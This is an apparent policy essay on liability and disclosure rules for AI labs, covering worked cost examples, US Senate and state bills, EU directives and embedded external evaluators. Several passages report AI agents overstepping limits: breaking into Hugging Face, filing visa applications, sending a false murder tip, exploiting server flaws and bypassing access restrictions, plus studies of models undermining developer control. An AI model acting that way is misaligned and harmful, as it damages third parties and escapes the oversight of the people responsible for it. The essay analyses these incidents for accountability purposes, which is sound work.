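### A $40 million precaution

To compare the rules, suppose a lab wants to sell an AI agent that works inside its customers' computer systems. The agent has a 6% chance of getting out of control and doing $1 billion of damage to people who never bought it. The lab could spend $40 million to build a monitoring system that would cut the chance to 1%.

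The monitoring system reduces the expected harm from $60 million (6% of $1 billion) to $10 million. This $50 million reduction is more than the system's $40 million cost, so a lab that leaves it out is negligent under Hand's test. The table assumes that the lab can pay any damages and that courts get the facts right.

| | Lab's expected cost with the system | Lab's expected cost without it | Harm that victims bear if the lab takes the cheaper course |
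|---|---|---|---|
| **Protection from suit** | $40 million | $0 | $60 million |
| **Negligence** | $40 million | $60 million | $10 million |
| **Strict liability** | $50 million | $60 million | $0 |

Product liability for a defective design would usually lead to the same result as negligence here, because a safer design was available at a reasonable cost.

The lab has an incentive to build the system under both negligence and strict liability. The two rules differ in who bears the $10 million of expected harm that remains when the lab has been careful. Under negligence the victims bear it, because the lab did nothing wrong, while under strict liability the lab pays for it.

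The liability rule also affects whether the lab sells the agent at all. Suppose the agent would earn $45 million before the cost of safety and would affect only the lab and the victims. Under negligence, the lab spends $40 million on monitoring, keeps $5 million and sells the agent, although the victims lose $10 million on average. Under strict liability, the lab would also have to compensate the victims, so it would lose $5 million and drops the product. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that negligence controls how carefully people do a dangerous thing, while strict liability also controls how much of it they do.

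Both rules work much less well if courts make mistakes. Under negligence, a lab could leave out the monitoring system and pay nothing if the jury would never learn that the system was possible. Under strict liability, the jury doesn't need to know that, but the victims still have to prove that this lab's agent caused the damage.

### When the lab can't pay

Now suppose that the lab has only $200 million in assets. If the agent does $1 billion of damage, the lab pays $200 million and goes bankrupt, and the victims lose the other $800 million. The lab's expected payment under strict liability is $12 million without the monitoring system and $2 million with it. Building the system saves the lab $10 million but costs $40 million, so strict liability alone won't make the lab build it. Under negligence, building the system would save the lab $12 million, which is still much less than it costs.

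With these numbers, strict liability makes the precaution worthwhile for the lab only if it has at least $800 million to lose. The largest labs have far more than that, but the incentive depends on the ratio between what a lab can pay and the harm it might cause. A company that could pay $1 trillion and might cause a $5 trillion catastrophe is in the same position as this small lab.

Compulsory insurance would give the lab a reason to build the monitoring system if the insurer could see what the lab was doing. Suppose the law required $1 billion of cover under strict liability. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs and profit, a fair premium would be $60 million without the system and $10 million with it. The lab would then build the system, because spending $40 million on it would save $50 million in premiums. The insurance would also compensate the victims of an accident.

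The lab gains by building the monitoring system only if its insurance cover exceeds $600 million. With cover of $500 million, the system would cut the premium by $25 million and the lab's own expected payments by $10 million. Together, these savings are less than the system costs.

An insurer that can't tell a careful lab from a careless one has to charge both the same. A lab then gets no discount for building a monitoring system, and because the insurer pays for accidents, the lab has less reason to build one than it had without insurance. So compulsory insurance only works if insurers inspect labs and set prices based on what they find, much as a fire insurer asks about sprinklers.

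It is also hard to say where the 6% would come from. Car insurers have records of millions of crashes, but nobody has a long record of escaped agents. Insurers also try to avoid losses that hit many customers at once, and a flaw in one popular model could affect thousands on the same day. The United States met a similar difficulty with nuclear power. Since 1957 it has required reactor operators to carry private insurance. It later added a shared industry fund for larger accidents, and it caps the industry's total liability. A cap makes the risk easier to insure, but it leaves the public or the taxpayer to bear any losses above it.

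### Why the firm pays and not the researcher

An individual researcher is the extreme case of a defendant who can't pay. A researcher with $500,000 in savings who cut the risk of an accident from 6% to 1% could lower their own expected payment by only $25,000. They also can't spend $40 million of the company's money without permission. The company sets the budget, chooses the launch date and collects the revenue. It can also buy insurance and spread the cost of an accident over all its customers.

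Suing the firm is easier for the victim as well. In common-law countries, an employee who injures somebody through carelessness at work is personally liable alongside the employer, but victims usually pursue the employer because it has the money. They don't have to prove which engineer contributed most to the failure, only that somebody at the company was careless.

Heavy personal liability would also drive many researchers out of the field, probably starting with those who worry most. They get a salary and perhaps some shares if a model succeeds, but would face ruin if it fails. University researchers who only publish a method are even less likely to have to pay. A court would have to find that they owed a duty of care to strangers whom a later user might harm, and courts have been slow to find such duties.

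Making the firm pay does less to deter the people who run it. Shareholders bear most of the cost of a fine, and an executive who ignored a warning may have left by the time a court imposes it. In a commentary for *Fortune*, Tsetis (2026) argues that the law should punish AI executives, not only their companies, if they knew they were endangering people. The threat of prison also deters the head of a company that cannot pay damages. But such a law needs a strict test of whether the accused knew of the danger, or companies will find a junior person to blame, as happened to the safety driver in the Uber case.

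### Advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity

The debate about these rules became urgent in July 2026, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 29 July, Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, proposed a solution from existing law in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). He points out that American courts already apply strict liability to "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste. A builder may need dynamite to dig a tunnel, but debris may land somewhere unexpected however careful everyone is.

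Porcaro argues that advanced AI fits this description because its makers say that their models are rapidly getting better at breaking into computer systems and that safeguards will always be imperfect. If so, some risk remains even when everybody takes reasonable care, and a negligence rule would leave the victims to bear it. In the worked example, this remaining risk is the last $10 million.

Under Porcaro's proposal, the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it might be "jointly and severally" liable for the harm, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. The father in the voice fraud, who can't find the caller, could then recover his money from whoever hosted the speech model. Porcaro expects that the first test of the idea may be a data breach or a scam that relied partly on a hosted model. He also thinks juries would not have to decipher cutting-edge research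 to decide what reasonable care was.

He admits that the argument might not succeed in court. Judges have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm to people or property, whereas most AI incidents so far have involved money or data. He thinks judges could extend the rule, especially if an attack on a computer system had physical effects. State legislatures could also adopt it without waiting for Congress, since this is mainly an area of state law.

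The traditional rule generally excludes activities in common use, which is another obstacle. Driving kills many people, but courts apply negligence to it because nearly everybody drives. More than a billion people use AI, so a judge might well treat a chatbot like a car. Porcaro's argument would be stronger if it covered a narrower activity that only a few organisations carry out, such as testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards switched off.

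He calls the OpenAI case a "perfect example" for strict liability because OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards. But the case also fits negligence, since OpenAI had left off monitoring that it used elsewhere. The best example for strict liability would be a lab that lost control of its agents even with all its safeguards on.

### The Senate proposals

On 30 September a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley told the hearing the principle was simple: "if you break it, you pay for it." Taken literally, that is strict liability, but the bill he introduced that week with the Democrat Chris Murphy is more cautious.

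Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes its terms. An agent's operator would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both would face criminal and civil penalties, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

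Frontier labs test their models for hacking ability, so they could hardly deny knowing about that ability. Because the bill also covers what a lab "should have known", a lab that avoided the tests could not use its ignorance as a defense. Most cases against developers would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is much the same question as in negligence. The careful lab in the worked example would owe nothing under this bill, and its victims would still bear the remaining $10 million.

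The senators want to change the hacking law because it fits agents badly. Prosecutors have to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break into anything. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that reports on the incident would read like a criminal indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, as saying he would not consider charges under the law "as the statute exists today". He wasn't sure that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI, thought the excuse of ignorance could work only for the first company to have such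 an incident, and said nobody could use it after the second or third.

Ohm said that victims could already sue under state negligence and product-liability law, though the results would be confusing for years. He urged Congress to go further than the bill and consider strict liability where an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. That rule would cover a hospital whose systems an agent had shut down, but it probably wouldn't have covered Hugging Face, which lost data and a good deal of staff time.

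The Republicans on the subcommittee were mostly more worried about China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said that if America paused, "we're not going to see China pause". Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, doubted that China's government, which censors the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Ernst's point is a better objection to a pause than to liability, since a lab that has to pay for the damage it causes can still go as fast as it likes if it causes none.

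The White House preferred liability to new rules. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that President Trump met AI executives the day before the hearing, and that they signed what he called a "morally binding" commitment to certain safety values. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the administration wanted lawsuits to keep AI safe, but experts warned that existing American law might not cover rogue agents. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) predicts that the policy will lead to conflicts over who pays.

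On 7 October, Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, proposed a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties need this help most because, unlike customers, they have no contract in which to negotiate who pays for an accident. Hugging Face, for example, had no contract with OpenAI about its tests and no way of knowing they were happening.

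### Open models and the place of regulation

Kahn reports three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The worked example supports the first objection, at least for companies that can't pay. The third follows if a lab has to pay for whatever its customers do with its model, because the lab may then decide it is safer to build the medical or legal product itself than to sell the model to a firm it can't supervise.

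The objection about open models is the most serious. Suppose a developer gives away a model that is worth $30 million to the people who use it and does $10 million of expected harm to others. Society gains from the release, but the developer earns nothing from it. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay the $10 million, so it would probably withhold the weights. A lab that sells access can at least recover the cost from its customers.

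Porcaro's version would avoid this, since it puts liability on the host and the user and not on the developer as such. But someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own machine is both host and user. If that person commits a crime with it, the victims have nobody to sue who has money. A lab could also escape liability by publishing its weights instead of hosting the model, which would reward it for giving up control. Lawmakers could make the developers of open models strictly liable as well, but victims would have trouble collecting from a Chinese company with no assets in America. The burden would therefore fall mainly on the American developers whom Congress wants to encourage.

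One compromise would be to hold developers of open models liable only for negligence, judged at the time of release. They would have to test the model and assess its marginal risk, but they wouldn't be liable for every harm that followed.

Some people go further than the White House and say that liability makes regulation unnecessary. In *The Real AI Fear*, a *Wall Street Journal* column, Kessler (2026) calls liability much more effective than regulation at making companies safe. He compares AI labs to Mercedes and BMW, which had permission in Germany to sell cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road but paused the feature this year. The carmakers cited costs. Kessler is convinced that they feared liability, because a court would probably blame the driver for a crash in a car with ordinary driver assistance and the manufacturer for a crash in one that drove itself. He may be right,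 but he is guessing at their motives. Even if he is right, the example would show that liability can keep a product off the road, but not that the product was dangerous.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wants both liability and regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he objects to investors such as Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks using liability as an argument against regulation. He had the same argument with Hawley at a 2023 Senate hearing, where Hawley said that agencies usually get captured by the industries they supervise and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and deals badly with harms such as mass misinformation. He also quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who points out that cars, planes and drugs are subject to government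 standards, checks and incident investigations as well as liability.

The worked example supports Marcus's position. A regulator could order the lab with $200 million to build the monitoring system before selling the agent, and the order would work no matter how little money the lab had. But the regulator would have to know that the system existed and was worth $40 million, and a lab may know that years before any official does. Hawley's fear of regulatory capture is also reasonable in an industry with so few companies and so much money, though by September 2026 he supported both liability and regulation.

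### The European Union

The European Union has gone further than Congress. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into their own laws. It replaces a 1985 directive that left people arguing about whether software was a product. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes on a disk, as a download or as an online service.

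A victim in the EU has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Judges may consider that a system keeps learning after it is sold, and a maker remains responsible for its own updates. If the technology is so complex that it would be excessively difficult for the victim to prove the defect or that it caused the damage, a court can presume that point once the victim has shown that it is likely.

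This is stricter than negligence but less strict than Porcaro's rule for dynamite. A maker can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. The defence could be important for AI, because labs are often surprised by what their models do. The careful lab in the worked example might therefore have to pay for its 1% accident, depending on what safety a court thought people were entitled to expect and whether anyone could have found the flaw.

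The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A student who posts a small model as a hobby therefore isn't liable under it for defects in the model, even if a company builds the model into a product and sells it. The company is liable for those defects, as well as for defects in the rest of the product. It is less clear how courts will treat a large company that gives its weights away to attract customers for something else. Courts may also have to decide whether a model counts as open-source when its licence restricts how people use it. The exemption partly addresses the objection about open models, since it protects volunteers and leaves the companies that profit from their work to pay.

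If the maker is based outside the EU, the directive also lets victims sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. This works well for a talking toy from China, but less well for a file that users download themselves.

The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim didn't use for work. A family in Paris whose son had died after conversations with a chatbot could claim under it, but the father who sent money to a cloned voice couldn't, because his loss was purely financial. Hugging Face couldn't either, because only individuals can claim.

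A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these cases. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault under national law. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused what the AI did. They could also have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The father and Hugging Face would therefore have to sue under the ordinary law of whichever country they chose, and would usually have to prove both that the lab was careless and that its carelessness caused their loss.

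## What labs should have to disclose, and to whom

Liability can make a lab pay for a hospital's new computers, but it can't bring back a child who died, and no lab could pay for a pandemic. It also works badly when nobody outside the lab knows what the lab did, and most of the evidence of carelessness is in the lab's own logs. The public knows mainly from OpenAI's own admission that the company had left a monitoring system off before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

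A duty to disclose lets other people learn of a danger before it does harm, and judge afterwards whether the lab was careful. But a lab shouldn't publish everything. A full account of how a model helped testers design a virus would be useful to someone who wanted to make one, so lawmakers have to decide who should receive each kind of information.

### What the public, a regulator and an inspector can find out

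In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. People watch this figure because a lab whose models help to build their successors may advance faster than its safety staff can follow. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR read a private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched the central estimate but made Anthropic seem surer than it was that the figure was below 2.

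Public disclosure lets journalists, rivals and customers compare a company's promises with its conduct, and a court can later hold the company to those promises. But outsiders can check only what the company chose to disclose, and the low scores in the Transparency Index suggest that companies disclose little when disclosure is voluntary.

Regulators can receive trade secrets and dangerous details in confidence. A regulator with reports from five labs may also notice that three of the labs had the same kind of accident, a pattern no single lab could see. But regulators usually read the labs' own summaries.

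An inspector inside the company can read the records behind a summary and question the people who made them. In May METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic report which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. With access to some unpublished material, METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release.

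### The duties in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) mostly works by making developers publish information. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about them and how they protect their models' weights. They must follow the framework and publish any important change to it, with reasons, within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. A company can black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full text for five years.

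California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers of all sizes must report critical safety incidents to it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 brought its coverage and publication duties close to those in California's law. Its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

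The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train it and have a policy on copyright. Suppliers must also keep technical documents for the authorities and give information to firms that build on the model, though open-source developers are mostly exempt from these last two duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a voluntary code that sets out these duties in more detail, while Meta refused. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software, but not these duties.

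| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
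| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protects staff who work on critical safety risks | Adds no protection to the state's general law | A separate directive protects employees, contractors and job applicants |

The Commission can also demand documents and examine a model itself. Officials in California and New York have no comparable right. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill that would have required yearly independent audits.

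The American fines are tiny for a frontier lab. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, whereas a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

The fine needed to deter a lab from hiding an incident depends on how likely the incident is to be discovered. Suppose a lab would lose $20 million of business if customers heard about an embarrassing incident. If it reports the incident, it loses the $20 million. If it hides the incident, it has a 10% chance of being discovered and losing the $20 million plus the fine, so hiding is cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds $180 million. If whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine just above $20 million is enough. If an inspector raises it to 90%, the fine needs to be only about $2.2 million. California's maximum of $1 million works only if the chance of discovery is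 above about 95%. A lab caught hiding an incident would also lose some trust, so the real thresholds are lower, but small fines still work only when discovery is likely.

That makes the gaps in whistleblower protection more serious. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people in the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on what they have done about it. An accountant who sees the company cut its safety budget has to rely on California's general law, which protects employees who report illegal conduct. That law may not help if the cut is dangerous but legal. New York's general law also covers reports of a substantial and specific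 danger to public health or safety, and it extends to former employees and contractors.

None of these laws clearly protects an employee who takes a concern to a private evaluator. Two of the researchers say OpenAI dismissed them in October for that kind of contact, which the company denies.

Federal politicians have tried to override the state laws. A 2025 budget bill included a long moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state rules on AI development. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 binds the labs unless Congress or a court blocks it.

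### Twenty visa applications and a false tip

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) adds that a model had also sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. The harm was small. The department processed none of the applications, which Kahn says were incomplete, and the police system marked the tip as spam.

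Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published the next day, describes other cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of these cases involved federal, state or local government websites. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

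Anthropic found the incidents in late September, apparently by searching old logs. It might have met a 15-day deadline that ran from discovery, even though the first application was about five months old, but it would have missed a 72-hour deadline. Neither deadline would have applied, because the events were too minor. Under SB 53, an incident is critical if stolen or altered weights, or a loss of control, cause death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The last category covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether even the break-in at Hugging Face qualifies, since it injured nobody.

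A high reporting threshold spares officials thousands of trivial reports, but it also hides the small failures that come before a large one. In American aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses in confidence to a separate system run by NASA. An AI regulator could similarly require labs to file short confidential reports of every unauthorised action outside their own systems, and public reports only for serious ones.

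The White House went much further than SB 53. Its Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who deal with the labs, declared that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it added. Kahn calls this the closest the administration had come to a mandate. But the officials cited no statute and didn't define an incident, and Curi and colleagues point out that the officials named no penalties or means of enforcement. A company that wanted to resist would have a reasonable case in court, though it might not want to antagonize an administration that had already held up its models.

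The officials also told Anthropic that they expected it to be fully transparent with the organisations involved and the public. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names seems the better practice, at least until the weaknesses are repaired. The owner of a website needs every detail, but the public mainly needs to know what the model did and how long the company took to notice.

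Requiring labs to disclose incidents immediately doesn't help when nobody at the lab has noticed one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 records of its models' hacking tests and reported three break-ins in July. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, Anthropic came across a set of records the search had missed and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. NPR reports that OpenAI has also been going through its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations affected. A useful law would require labs to keep such records, search them regularly and report what they find.

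### Evaluators inside the labs

Inspection can expose problems even before an inspector reads anything. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it was preparing to show its records to someone else. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped much earlier in development. Testing the model alone also can't reveal risks that depend on the company's habits, such as how quickly staff respond to an alarm.

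Amodei promised in September to admit outside evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

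Altman soon followed with a similar promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, describes narrower arrangements with four organisations:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Apollo Research will place six people in the company for four months to examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
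- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire, a company that studies models' inner workings, will help to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks like contract work, and he repeats a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

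Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access, and reads the report in advance and can ask for redactions. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish its results on such models. That is the most damaging restriction, because the summer's accidents happened during internal use. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, which is some protection, although the Foundation isn't very independent of the business. Transluce accepts no payment, and will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

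OpenAI can't remove an Apollo Research finding simply because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must tell the company before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter a nervous employee from contacting them.

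In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to OpenAI staff and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. OpenAI answered that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved.

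### Inspection by consent

These programmes are real inspection in that evaluators have already found and published things the labs would hardly have chosen to advertise. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May and was still invited in. The outside report on the Hugging Face attack also embarrassed OpenAI. The right to describe what a company withheld matters too, because readers can then give less weight to conclusions reached without that information. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but insists that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

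But the labs agreed to all this voluntarily and can back out. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

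METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence can be withheld when publication requires a lab's consent. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", but removing such information protects profits as much as it protects safety. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions mattered and to list, in general terms, what was missing. That helps readers see how much they have to take on trust, but they still can't check the argument.

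Money is another weak point. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Accenture's main business includes helping other firms adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology.

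The comparison with banks is useful partly because of the differences. American bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't send them home or choose which employees they meet. However, their findings are generally confidential, so METR can tell the public much more than they can. Legal powers also don't ensure that banks fix their problems. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023.

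A law could combine the two arrangements by requiring every large frontier lab to admit evaluators appointed by a regulator and funded by an industry levy. The evaluators would send the regulator a full report and publish a version from which the regulator had removed dangerous details. The lab could object to a disclosure, but the regulator would decide.

This would give the government a lot of influence inside companies it also has disputes with. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, officials stationed at the company could have learned a lot about how long it could hold out. An appointing body that doesn't answer directly to the White House, and a ban on using inspection records for anything except safety, would reduce that danger. Until lawmakers create a system like this, an evaluator who wants to see more has to ask the lab.
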